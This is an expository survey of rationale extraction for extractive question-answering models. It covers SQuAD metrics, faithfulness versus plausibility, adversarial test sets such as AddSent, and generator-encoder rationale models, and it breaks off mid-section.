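# Extracting rationales from question-answering models without adversarial test sets or built-in explanation modules

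## Reading-comprehension models and what counts as a rationale

In extractive question answering, a neural network answers a question by marking a span of words in a given passage. It returns only that span, without showing which parts of the passage led to the answer. Rationale extraction is one way to identify them. It selects a subset of the input words and presents them as the reason for the model's prediction. This is useful because a model can reach a correct answer by relying on the wrong sentence, or on a coincidence of wording that will not recur in the next passage, and readers cannot tell this from the answer alone.

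### The task and its scores

The standard dataset for the task is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to read Wikipedia paragraphs, write up to five questions on each, and highlight the answers in the text. They encouraged the workers to use their own words and disabled copying from the paragraph. The dataset contains 107,785 questions on 536 articles. For example, one paragraph explains that precipitation is condensed water vapor that falls under gravity. The answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity", and the answer to another question on the paragraph is "within a cloud".

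The dataset has no list of answer choices. A paragraph of 250 words, which is about typical, contains more than 31,000 possible spans, and a system has to pick one. Neural models make this manageable by predicting where the answer starts and where it ends. BERT, a model from Google, has the simplest version. By its last layer the network has computed a vector $T_i$ for each word $i$, and training has produced a "start vector" $S$. The probability that the answer starts at word $i$ is

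$$P_{\text{start}}(i) = \frac{e^{S \cdot T_i}}{\sum_j e^{S \cdot T_j}}$$

The dot product $S \cdot T_i$ gives each word a raw score, and the exponentials and division, together called softmax, turn the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A second vector, $E$, does the same for the end. The model returns the span from $i$ to $j$, with $j$ no earlier than $i$, that has the highest total $S \cdot T_i + E \cdot T_j$. This span also has the highest product of start and end probabilities, since the denominators are the same for every span. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probabilities of the correct start and end. The training target contains only those two positions and does not record which other words make the answer correct.

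Researchers score the answers by exact match and F1. Exact match is the percentage of questions on which the model's answer is identical to one of the human answers. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. Rajpurkar and colleagues mention a case where one person answered "monsoon trough" and another answered "movement of the monsoon trough". Suppose the first is the reference and the second is the prediction. Scoring ignores punctuation and articles, so the prediction has four words, two of them correct. Precision (the share of predicted words that are correct) is 2/4, and recall (the share of reference words that the prediction contains) is 2/2. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, about 0.67, while exact match is zero. If a question has several human answers, the best match counts. The reported score is the average over all questions.

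The same procedure gives a human score by treating one worker's answer as a prediction and the others as references. People reached 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1 on the first version of the dataset, and 82.3% and 91.2% on version 1.1, which most later work uses.

### Four models

In *A Framework for Rationale Extraction for Deep QA models* (2021), Ramnath, Nema and colleagues tried to extract rationales from four models published between 2016 and 2018. All four rely on attention, which computes weights between words and uses them to mix information from one word's vector into another's.

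*Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2016) introduced BiDAF, which compares every passage word with every question word and computes attention in both directions. A recurrent network, which processes words in sequence, then processes the result. *Dynamic Coattention Networks For Question Answering* (Xiong, Zhong and Socher, 2016) introduced the Dynamic Coattention Network (DCN), which also relates question and passage in both directions but re-estimates the answer's start and end several times, so it can recover from a bad first guess. *QANet* (Yu, Dohan and colleagues, 2018) replaced the recurrent parts with convolutions, which combine neighbouring words, and self-attention, which relates every word to every other. The resulting model trained 3 to 13 times faster than recurrent ones. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes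 a model that first learns from books and Wikipedia by predicting hidden words. Fine-tuning it on SQuAD adds only the start and end vectors as new parameters.

| System | Exact match (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DCN | 66.2 | 75.9 |
| BiDAF | 68.0 | 77.3 |
| QANet | 82.2 | 88.6 |
| BERT (large version) | 85.1 | 91.8 |
| Humans, version 1.1 | 82.3 | 91.2 |

These are test scores for single models. The comparison is a little uneven because BERT's developers also trained it on a second question-answering dataset, and QANet's added paraphrased passages. A single model had passed the human F1 score by the end of 2018, and all four models are now outdated. Current language models mostly write their answers instead of marking them in the passage. The older models remain convenient for studying rationales because removing a word from the passage either changes the answer or leaves it the same.

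These models also differ in how much their design reveals about what each layer does. BiDAF and DCN each have a layer designed to compare the question with the passage. BERT's layers have no such assigned roles, as Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2020) noted in *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA*.

### Sufficient and necessary words

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for models that give reasons, describes rationales as snippets that support an output. A human rationale is the set of words that people mark as needed to reach the answer, while a model's rationale is the set that some method identifies as the reason for the model's prediction. An example from Ramnath and colleagues shows that the two can differ considerably.

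The question is "What color pants did the Broncos wear in Super Bowl 50?" According to the passage, the team "elected to wear their road white jerseys with matching white pants". The answer, "white", occurs four times in the passage: twice in that clause, once in a remark about the team's white uniforms, and once in a sentence about what the team wore in Super Bowl XXXII. Exact match compares only strings, so a model that marks the "white" of "white jerseys" scores as well as one that marks the "white" of "white pants". DCN and BERT both answered correctly, but the rationale extracted for DCN pointed to "white jerseys", while the one for BERT consisted only of "pants".

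A set of words is *sufficient* if the model gives the same answer when it receives only those words and the question. A set is *necessary* if removing all of its words together changes the answer.

The rationale extracted from BERT, "pants", is necessary but not sufficient. It is necessary by construction, because the extraction method removes words until the answer changes. It is not sufficient because an extractive model can only return words from the passage, and a passage cut down to "pants" does not contain the answer, "white". The phrase "matching white pants" could easily be sufficient but not necessary. A model might return "white" from those three words alone, and might still return it after they are deleted, because the sentence about Super Bowl XXXII also mentions white jerseys and pants. When a passage repeats its evidence, each copy can be sufficient without being necessary.

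The whole passage is trivially both sufficient and necessary, so a useful definition must also require a rationale to be short. Ramnath and colleagues use the definition from *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019), in which an explanation is the smallest set of items whose joint removal changes the prediction. This definition requires the words to be necessary but doesn't require them to be sufficient. DeYoung and colleagues instead require a rationale to be sufficient and allow it to leave out further evidence for the same prediction. Two papers can therefore both report "rationales" for the same model and mean different things, and a good result under one definition doesn't guarantee a good result under the other.

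### Faithful and plausible rationales

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an interpretation *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. Researchers also count a rationale as plausible when it matches the words people marked.

A person explaining the Broncos answer would probably point to "white pants", which makes DCN's "white jerseys" look like a mistake. The mistake, if there is one, could be the model's or the extraction method's, and the highlighted words alone can't show which. If DCN did depend on the jerseys, the rationale is faithful, and a more sensible-looking one would have misdescribed the model. If DCN depended on something else, the extraction method is at fault. Ramnath and colleagues conclude from the example that DCN's reasoning was not entirely correct,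 which assumes the rationale is faithful. When they call BERT's rationale incomplete, they are judging its plausibility, because their standard is what a human reader would need.

Jacovi and Goldberg think it dangerous to confuse how convincing an explanation is with how faithfully it reflects the model's reasoning. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation that is convincing but wrong may be the worst case. They also argue that evaluations of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They rule out comparison with correct answers too, since an explanation method should work on a model's errors as well as its successes.

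Testing whether explanations help people make better decisions also doesn't show whether the explanations reflect how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have no connection with how the model works.

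The remaining option is to intervene on the input. If the supposedly important words matter, erasing them should change the answer, and erasing the unimportant ones should not. These tests of necessity and sufficiency provide evidence about faithfulness, but, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, they assume that different parts of the input contribute independently. The Broncos passage violates that assumption because it repeats the evidence. A model may have used the first mention of white pants but rely on the later one when the first is erased. The deletion test would then wrongly indicate that the first mention played no role.

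They expect that no method will be faithful in every case, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses some information. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking how far a method can be trusted for a given model, task or kind of input. A method might be good enough for classifying the sentiment of movie reviews but not for question answering.

A *post hoc* method explains a finished model without retraining or changing it. Other methods build the explanation into the model, and some researchers expect these explanations to be more faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that this claim needs checking like any other, and use attention as their example. Attention weights cannot be assumed to give a rationale, even though Seo and colleagues describe BiDAF's attention from question to passage as picking out the words that are critical for answering. When Serrano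 and Smith erased the single highest attention weight in a set of text classifiers, the decision stayed the same in the vast majority of cases. The input with the largest weight was therefore usually not necessary on its own, although several highly weighted words may be necessary together.

### The complaint of 2021

Ramnath and colleagues motivate their framework by criticising the techniques available at the time. Some of these, they write, depend on adversarial datasets, in which test examples are altered to mislead models while leaving the correct answer unchanged for a human reader. The others rely on new models with an explicit component for producing explanations. They consider both approaches time-consuming and hard to extend to existing models and new datasets. Building an adversarial dataset that exposes most of a model's weaknesses takes a lot of work, and a component trained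 as part of one model can't help analyse another model that lacks it.

This claim concerns how many resources the methods need and how widely they apply, and the paper measures neither. The two groups also leave out post hoc methods such as LIME, which the paper's own survey of earlier work includes. LIME feeds a model many altered copies of one input and fits a simple, readable model to the results, so it needs no adversarial dataset or added component. Ramnath and colleagues say that nobody had yet used methods of this sort on the more complex reading-comprehension models. That seems too strong, because their own 2020 study had already applied integrated gradients, the scoring method on which the 2021 framework is based, to BERT on SQuAD.

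The part of the complaint about adversarial data has a further difficulty, because explaining one answer is a different task from characterising a model over many. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) defines adversarial accuracy as an average over a test set, so the metric describes how a model behaves in general but doesn't explain why it returned "white" to the question about the Broncos. Attribution scores can also be used to describe general behaviour. The 2020 study took the five highest-scoring passage words at each layer of BERT and found that the share that also appeared in the question fell from about 23% in the first layer to 12% in the last. This finding is informative about BERT on SQuAD but doesn't explain any particular answer.

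A researcher can average explanations of individual answers but cannot recover the reason for one answer from the average. This is probably the best argument for the approach of Ramnath and colleagues, and it does not depend on adversarial datasets being expensive. The cost argument is stronger against built-in explanations, because someone with a finished model and one puzzling answer may be unable to retrain the model, and a retrained model would be a different one anyway.

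## Inferring a model's reasons from adversarial test sets

Researchers usually build adversarial test sets to learn why a model fails as well as how often. They alter the test examples in ways that should mislead only a model that relies on a particular shortcut, such as looking for the sentence that shares the most words with the question. If the model fails, they conclude that it relies on that shortcut. Jia and Liang applied this reasoning to SQuAD in 2017 by adding one misleading sentence to each paragraph.

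### Building a misleading sentence

Adversarial examples for image classifiers rely on changes too small for people to see, and a classifier that gives a different label after such a change is oversensitive. Text has no equivalent, because replacing even one word can change a sentence's meaning, and automatic paraphrasing was too unreliable at the time. Jia and Liang therefore kept the original paragraph, question and answer, and added a sentence to the end of the paragraph. The sentence had to resemble the question without contradicting the correct answer. A model that answered incorrectly because of the added sentence would show what they call *overstability*, a failure to distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that only shares some of its words.

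Their main procedure, AddSent, has four steps. Their example is the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program changes the question so that it asks about something else. It swaps nouns and adjectives for antonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. It swaps names and numbers for close neighbours in GloVe, a set of word vectors that places words used in similar contexts near each other. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
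2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the correct one. Jia and Liang had defined 26 types and chosen one fake answer for each. The correct answer here counts as a proper noun, so the fake answer is "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
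4. Five crowdworkers independently correct the sentence, and three others throw out versions that are ungrammatical or that contradict the correct answer.

AddSent then tries each approved version on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. The AddOneSent variant picks an approved version at random, so it needs no access to the model.

AddAny doesn't require its text to be grammatical. It starts with ten random common words and works through them one position at a time. At each position, it tries 20 other common words and every word in the question, and keeps the word that lowers the model's expected F1 the most. The result is gibberish containing many question words. AddCommon runs the same search using only common words.

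### How far the scores fell

Jia and Liang used 1,000 random questions from SQuAD's development set. AddSent lowered the average F1 of sixteen published models from 75.4 to 36.4. They ran the other searches on four of these models, the single and combined versions of BiDAF and of another recurrent network, Match-LSTM. AddAny lowered the average F1 of those four to 6.7.

AddSent overstates how much the added sentences mislead people, whose scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5. It takes the worst result from up to five versions, and people make occasional mistakes on any question, so they have more chances to fail even if the added sentence is harmless. On AddOneSent, which has no such selection, they scored 89.2. The selection lowers the models' scores too, so the fairer comparison uses AddOneSent, where the sixteen models average 46.6, a loss of about 29 points, compared with 3.4 for people.

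The wrong answers also came from different places. When a model failed on AddSent after answering the original question correctly, it marked a span in the added sentence 96.6% of the time. For people the figure was 27.3%. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the added sentences that had fooled the combined BiDAF model and found only one that could pass as a real answer to the question. (The program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".)

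They then tried to fix the fault by retraining. Crowdsourcing corrections for the whole training set would have cost too much, so they used the raw sentences from the first three steps. BiDAF's score on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, with almost no loss on ordinary questions. But when they changed the list of fake answers and put the added sentence at the start of the paragraph, the retrained model scored only 39.2, against the original model's 34.3. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. A high score on an adversarial test can therefore be as misleading about a model's reasons as a high score on an ordinary test.

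Retraining can also correct one fault while introducing another. Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization*, trained BERT on examples altered in ways that changed their meaning, including AddSent examples. The retrained model reached an F1 of 77.8 on new examples of that type, but 26.4 on examples reworded with synonyms, which keep the meaning. A BERT model without adversarial training scored 73.1 on the reworded examples.

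### Scrambled words

In *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned the large version of BERT on multiple-choice questions, then added unreadable, scrambled words to the test examples. They reasoned that if accuracy dropped sharply, BERT must depend too heavily on matching keywords.

One attack appends the shuffled words of the question and all the wrong options to the passage. For a question about when someone woke up, with the options "9:00 am" and "seven o'clock", the passage gained the string "time in they 00 the wake What am morning up: 9?" Another leaves the passage unchanged and replaces each wrong option with a scrambled sentence from it. Separate experiments altered the training data instead, by shuffling or removing passages, and tested the resulting models on normal questions.

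The table gives percent accuracy on RACE, which comes from English exams for Chinese middle and high schools, and MCScript, which covers everyday activities.

| Setting | RACE, middle school | RACE, high school | MCScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| Normal training and test | 75.6 | 64.7 | 87.7 |
| Test: scrambled question and options added to passage | 41.0 | 34.5 | 36.2 |
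| Test: wrong options replaced by scrambled passage sentence | 48.3 | 43.3 | 14.5 |
| Training: passage words shuffled | 63.2 | 56.6 | 86.5 |
| Training: passages removed | 48.1 | 51.5 | 76.8 |
| Training: passages and questions removed | 41.9 | 45.3 | 72.5 |

The MCScript results under attack are the most informative because they are below chance. If the scrambled text had only made BERT guess at random, accuracy should have been around 50%. At 14.5% accuracy, BERT chose a meaningless string over a readable correct answer in most cases, so the words in the string must have led to that choice.

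Si and colleagues conclude that BERT relies on keywords and is insensitive to word order, but their results on a third dataset, a set of dialogues called DREAM, count against the claim about word order. When they appended the correct answer to every wrong option, BERT's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 47.9%. It rose to 76.1% when they also scrambled the words of these wrong options. A model that ignored word order would have scored about the same with and without the scrambling.

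The training results support a narrower claim than the attacks do, because a model trained on shuffled passages is a different model from one trained on normal passages. Its score shows how well a model can do on that dataset using keywords alone. On MCScript, it scores almost as high as the normally trained model. On the middle-school part of RACE, it scores 12 points lower, so the normally trained BERT probably did learn something from word order. The scores with only the answer options are far above chance, which points to a fault in the datasets. Something about the wording of the options must reveal which one is correct.

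### Finding the ignored words first

AddSent tests a guess, made in advance, that models match words. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, instead measured which question words a model used and which it ignored. They did this with integrated gradients, which scores each input word by its contribution to the model's output. They then wrote altered questions to exploit what they found.

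Their first model answers questions about images. Asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?", it correctly answered "very". The scores showed that it relied on only a few words, among them "how" and "bricks". Mudrakarta and colleagues changed "symmetrical" to "spherical", and the answer was still "very". Replacing a question's subject with an unrelated noun such as "childhood" or "tweet" left 75.6% of the model's correct answers unchanged.

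Another test measured how few words the model needed. With completely empty questions, it kept 44.3% of its accuracy just from looking at the image. With every word except "color" deleted from all questions, it kept more than half its accuracy, much of which the image alone can explain.

Mudrakarta and colleagues also attacked the model by adding words with high attribution scores but little content. Putting "in not many words" in front of each question lowered accuracy from 61.1% to 32.5%, and three such phrases together lowered it to 19%. To separate the effect of these particular words from the effect of adding any words at all, they used control phrases such as "tell me", whose words were unimportant according to the attribution scores. Three of those together lowered accuracy only to 46.9%.

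The second model, Neural Programmer, answers questions about tables by choosing a series of operations to run on them. Content-free phrases cut its accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%, while control phrases cut it to 27.1%. It also reached some correct answers for bad reasons. For "which nation earned the most gold medals?", its operations included "first", which takes the top row. That worked because the table happened to list the nations in order of medals. On a set of altered tables designed to expose this kind of shortcut, accuracy fell to 23%.

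For SQuAD, Mudrakarta and colleagues took 1,000 AddSent examples that QANet had answered correctly before the adversarial sentence was added. The added sentence fooled QANet in 508 of them. Attacks failed 63% of the time when the added sentence left out a noun or adjective from the question that had a high attribution score, and 40% of the time otherwise. This is what one would expect if QANet relied on the high-scoring words.

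The difference is real but too small to predict much about individual questions. Using this rule to predict whether an attack would work would be right a little over 60% of the time, compared with 51% for always predicting success. Mudrakarta and colleagues also repaired some failed attacks by restoring the missing word. "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco" did not fool QANet on the question "Who was Count of Melfi", but "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Melfi" did. Three of their five published repairs also moved the sentence to the start of the paragraph, so the restored word may not be the only reason they worked.

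This work combines attribution with adversarial data, which makes it hard to treat the two as rival approaches, as Ramnath and colleagues do in their complaint. Mudrakarta and colleagues used attribution scores to choose which alterations to try, and the success of the alterations was evidence that the scores were right. Like the 2020 study of BERT, the work is also a counterexample to the claim that nobody had used attribution methods on complex reading-comprehension models, although it scored the words of the question, not the passage. The combined approach is less general than AddSent, because integrated gradients requires access to the inside of a neural network, whereas AddSent works on any system that returns an answer.

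Halbe (2020), in *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights*, found that phrases built this way can carry over between models. He computed the scores on one image model and tried the phrases on two others, using questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs. The strongest phrases lowered both models' accuracy to near what it was on empty questions, in one case from 53% to 38%. But when he swapped question words to change the meaning, the models mostly answered "unanswerable", which he takes as a sign that they did not depend too much on the image. This is weak evidence, since one of the models already gave that answer to 58% of the unaltered questions. Still, a model can be easy to mislead with added phrases without showing the same overstability when words change.

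### From being fooled to answering

Jia and Liang, like Si and colleagues, observe that shared words mislead a model and conclude that it normally finds answers by using shared words. We can examine this conclusion by asking what a model would do if it relied entirely on them.

Suppose a model took its answer from whichever sentence shared the most words with the question. The ABC question has six content words, and the sentence about NBC keeps four of them ("division", "handles", "television" and "distribution"). The model would take its answer from the NBC sentence if the real answer sentence shared only three words with the question, but not if it shared five. It would be using the same bad method in both cases, so getting an altered example right doesn't show that the model understood it.

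Two patterns in the AddSent results are consistent with word overlap influencing the models. Among the questions that the combined BiDAF model still answered correctly under attack, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those on which it failed. The model also did better under attack on short questions, where changing one word leaves the added sentence with little overlap. Together with the 96.6% of errors that came from the added sentence, these patterns are decent evidence of that influence, but they are still correlations, since short questions and questions copied closely from the paragraph may simply be easier.

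Even if word overlap influences a model's answers, the model may not rely on it alone. It could also use other cues, such as the expected answer type and the sentence's grammar, and do well on ordinary questions because the cues agree. The sentence that AddSent adds has a lot of word overlap with the question, an answer of the right type and a fixed position at the end of the paragraph. When the model picks that sentence, the result doesn't show which of these features was responsible or how the model would weigh them in a normal paragraph.

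Added text can also lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to overlap with the question. AddCommon, which doesn't deliberately include question words, lowered the average F1 of the four models from 75.7 to 46.1. This result doesn't explain AddSent's success, because AddCommon searches many word sequences for one that works. A better control would have been a grammatical sentence with the same fake answer and no words from the question, but Jia and Liang did not include one.

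Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) provide something close to that control for newer models in *The Intrusion Pathway*. They put unrelated statements before simple prompts and measured the score that a language model gave to the correct next word. For example, placing "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the score for "Berlin", although the added sentence suggests no other city. They traced part of the effect to a small set of attention heads, the units that move information between words. In the five models they studied, preventing about ten of these heads from taking information from the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average. A drop in performance after adding text could therefore have any of several internal causes, and separating them took an intervention inside the model.

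Even with better controls, the failure rate would still be an average across questions. For any single question, the researcher has only the model's answers before and after the alteration.

In one of Jia and Liang's examples, the question is which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The combined BiDAF model correctly answered "John Elway", but switched to "Jeff Dean" after they added a sentence saying that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. The switch shows which name the model picked when both were present, but not whether "38", "Super Bowl XXXIII" or something else had originally led it to Elway. To find that out, one would have to change those parts of the original paragraph.

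Si and colleagues come closer to explaining a single answer in one case study. They emptied the wrong option of a two-option question and refilled it one scrambled word at a time, recording BERT's probability for the correct answer after each word. Overall, the probability fell from 0.893 to 0.099. Adding "number" lowered it from 0.794 to 0.458, which they attribute to a match with the figure "38.25" in the question. But adding "found", which matches nothing in the question, lowered it from 0.496 to 0.265. These measurements show in detail how the wrong option became attractive, but they don't identify the words in the passage that had supported the right answer.

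### What the test sets cost

AddSent takes a lot of human work, mainly in its fourth step. Five workers edit each sentence, so 1,000 questions produce up to 5,000 edited sentences, which other workers then have to check. AddAny needs no workers but takes a lot of computation. For a ten-word question, it tries about 30 words at each of ten positions, which takes about 300 queries to the model per pass. Six passes take about 1,800 queries. If the first three passes fail, the search adds four more starting sequences, which can bring the total above 5,000 queries for a single question.

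Other adversarial data takes very little work to produce. Ramnath and colleagues cite the study by Si and colleagues as an example of the adversarial approach, but its attacks need only a program that shuffles words and checks the result. Mudrakarta and colleagues needed a few hand-written phrases for each model.

Researchers can also reuse AddSent's approved sentences to test other models, with at most a few queries per question, and the sentences transfer well. Those chosen to fool the single Match-LSTM model lowered the single BiDAF model's F1 from 75.5 to 40.3, not far from the 34.3 that resulted from choosing sentences for BiDAF itself. AddAny's word sequences transfer less well. Those tuned to Match-LSTM left BiDAF's F1 at 57.1, while those tuned to BiDAF lowered it to 4.8, so the search has to run again for each model.

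Later researchers reused the AddSent data. Mudrakarta and colleagues took their 1,000 SQuAD cases from it, and Zhou and colleagues used it to show that BERT had the same problem, with an F1 of 82.7 on ordinary examples and 48.8 on the altered ones. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) still used a related resource, the unanswerable questions that crowdworkers wrote to look answerable for SQuAD 2.0 in 2018, to compare explanations for Llama-3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models.

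The complaint that adversarial datasets are hard to extend is therefore mostly wrong for new models. It is more valid for new datasets, because each needs its own misleading sentences. Reuse is also limited because a model trained on the same kind of examples can learn to avoid the misleading sentences without improving at reading comprehension, as BiDAF did.

Language models have since taken over much of the manual work. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) prompts a model to write a distracting document that makes a problem harder without changing the correct answer, which is essentially AddSent's specification. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) used a standard keyword search to retrieve Wikipedia passages on the topic of each question, then had GPT-4o mini remove any that contained the answer. People still have to check the results if the labels matter. Wang, Chu and colleagues had two language models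 screen every item in their test set, *MisleadQA* (2026). A human reviewer then inspected the 266 items the models flagged and excluded 64.

### Current language models and distracting passages

Distracting text still lowers the accuracy of language models that answer from retrieved documents. In *NanoKnow* (2026), a small model called nanochat scored 0.447 when given a passage with the answer plus one irrelevant passage, and 0.378 when given four irrelevant passages with it. The kind of distraction also matters. In *Sieve and Sage* (2026), which changed one retrieved document at a time, conflicting and adversarial documents caused clear drops. *MUDDLE* (2026) cites earlier work in which some off-topic documents improved the answers.

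The study by Wang and colleagues is the most useful for comparison with AddSent, because it separates two ways a passage can mislead. Each of its 959 multiple-choice questions comes with a correct passage and two misleading ones that support the same wrong answer. For example, if a question asks for California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015, one misleading passage correctly states the wage for 2016, and the other falsely gives the 2016 figure as the wage for 2015. Wang and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and counted only questions that a model could answer without any passage.

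| Passages given | Wrong answer chosen: true passage about something else (%) | Wrong answer chosen: false passage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading passage alone | 29.3 | 75.4 |
| With correct passage, both orders averaged | 0.9 | 21.0 |
| Correct passage first | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| Misleading passage first | 1.4 | 38.1 |

AddSent's sentences resemble the true passages about something else, because they concern a different entity or date and appear next to a paragraph that contains the correct answer. In that arrangement, the models gave the wrong answer less than 1% of the time. The overstability seen in 2017 seems to have largely disappeared under these conditions, but the conditions are easy, because each passage is a single claim that states its date, place or subject, and the models could already answer the questions without the passages. Showing how much of the improvement comes from better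 reading would require a test with long paragraphs and unfamiliar facts.

The 21% for false passages may reflect misplaced trust in a source rather than word matching. A false passage contradicts the correct one, so a human reader with only the two passages couldn't tell which to believe. Such an example would not be valid by Jia and Liang's standard, which requires the correct answer to remain correct for a human reader. The strong effect of order is harder to justify, because coming first doesn't make a passage more credible. In Wang and colleagues' prompts, the first passage was also the one nearest the question, so they can't tell which of these positions the models favour. They did not test larger proprietary models, and they switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that offer it.

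They also told the models to use only passages that apply to the question and otherwise to abstain. When the models had only the true passage about something else, this roughly halved the rate of wrong answers, from 29.3% to 15.1%, but raised abstentions from 12.2% to 77.9%. Accuracy fell even when the correct passage was present.

The models may make these errors because they fail to detect that a passage concerns the wrong year or place. To check this, Wang and colleagues asked the models, for 200 of the questions, whether the passage applied. The models correctly rejected the true but inapplicable passages only 62.4% of the time. Among questions where a model had correctly rejected the passage, it still chose the wrong answer 20.3% of the time when given only that passage. The models judged the passage and answered the question in separate requests, so they may have missed the mismatch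 while answering, or detected it and given the wrong answer anyway.

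## Models trained to select their own rationale

An adversarial test set can show that a model is easy to mislead, but not which words led to a particular answer. Another approach is to build a model in two parts. The first part selects some of the input words as the rationale, and the second makes the prediction from those words alone. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained a model of this kind without human rationales in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*.

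### The generator and the encoder

The *generator* reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of selection. Sampling from these probabilities produces a binary mask $z$, in which $z_t$ is 1 if word $t$ is selected and 0 otherwise. The *encoder* receives only the selected words and predicts the target $y$. In the main experiment, the target is a reviewer's star rating for one aspect of a beer, rescaled to between 0 and 1. If the reviewer gave the beer five stars for its looks, the rationale might be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

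The training data contains only reviews and ratings, so the cost function has to define a good rationale:

$$\text{cost}(z, x, y) = \lVert \text{enc}(z, x) - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

The squared error makes the selected words sufficient for the prediction. The term with $\lambda_1$ counts the selected words, which keeps the rationale short. The term with $\lambda_2$ counts the places where the selection starts or stops, which favours phrases over scattered words. For the beer reviews, Lei and colleagues set $\lambda_2$ to twice $\lambda_1$. Four consecutive words in the middle of a review then add $4\lambda_1$ to the loss for their length and another $4\lambda_1$ for one start and one stop. Four separate words add $20\lambda_1$ in total because they have four starts and four stops.

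Neural networks learn by making small changes to their weights that lower the loss. This works for the encoder but not directly for the generator, because a word is either in the rationale or out of it. A tiny change in the generator's weights usually leaves a given mask unchanged, so the loss stays the same and doesn't show which way to adjust the weights.

The expected cost, averaged over all possible masks according to their probabilities, does change smoothly. But the average review has about 145 words and therefore more than $10^{43}$ possible masks, far too many to add up. Lei and colleagues estimate the gradient from a few sampled masks instead. The derivative of a probability $p$ equals $p$ times the derivative of $\log p$, so for the generator's weights $\theta$,

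$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta}\, \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{cost} \cdot \frac{\partial \log p(z \mid x)}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

The right-hand side is an average over masks that the generator produces. Training can therefore sample a few masks, compute the loss for each and lower their probabilities in proportion to those losses, so that masks with low loss become more likely relative to those with high loss. The estimate is noisy because a single loss for the whole mask doesn't indicate which of the selected words helped. Early in training, the generators mostly picked words from the wrong sentences.

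### Beer reviews and forum questions

Annotators had labelled each sentence in 994 reviews with the aspect of the beer it discussed. Lei and colleagues measured precision as the percentage of selected words that came from sentences about the right aspect. They compared their generator with an attention model and a support vector machine (SVM), a simpler classifier that weights single words and word pairs.

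| Method | Appearance (%) | Smell (%) | Palate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Generator, each word chosen independently | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Generator, choices depend on earlier ones | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

All four methods selected about 13% of the words for appearance and 7% for the other two aspects. The generator's advantage over attention is large, but Lei and colleagues made the task easier by training on a subset of reviews in which the ratings for different aspects were less correlated. In the full set, the correlation was strong, since people who like a beer's taste tend to like its smell too, and a model could predict the rating for smell from a sentence about taste.

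Precision here measures plausibility. The encoder necessarily depends on the selected words because it receives nothing else. In this experiment, the prediction error with only a few words extracted was only slightly higher than that of the best encoder given the full text.

The other experiment used AskUbuntu, a forum where people ask about the Ubuntu operating system. The model ranked 20 candidate questions by similarity to a given question. Lei and colleagues scored the rankings by mean average precision, which is higher when the similar questions are near the top. A rationale with about 12% of the words in the question's body scored 54.6, compared with 53.0 for the full body and 60.0 for the title. Leaving out most of the body did not lower the score because the body often contains irrelevant detail.

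Neither experiment involved reading comprehension. A few adjectives can show what a reviewer thought of a beer's smell, but answering a question about a passage may require a name from one sentence and a date from another.

### Selecting a sentence to answer from

Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, applied the idea to questions and avoided the sampled gradient by selecting whole sentences. Their model splits the document into sentences and runs BERT separately on each one, together with the question. It also runs BERT on the question with no sentence at all. Each run produces a raw score for every possible label, and the highest of these scores counts as the confidence $c_i$ for sentence $i$. Training minimises a weighted sum of the losses $l_i$ of the separate predictions:

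$$\sum_i w_i\, l_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{c_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/\tau}}$$

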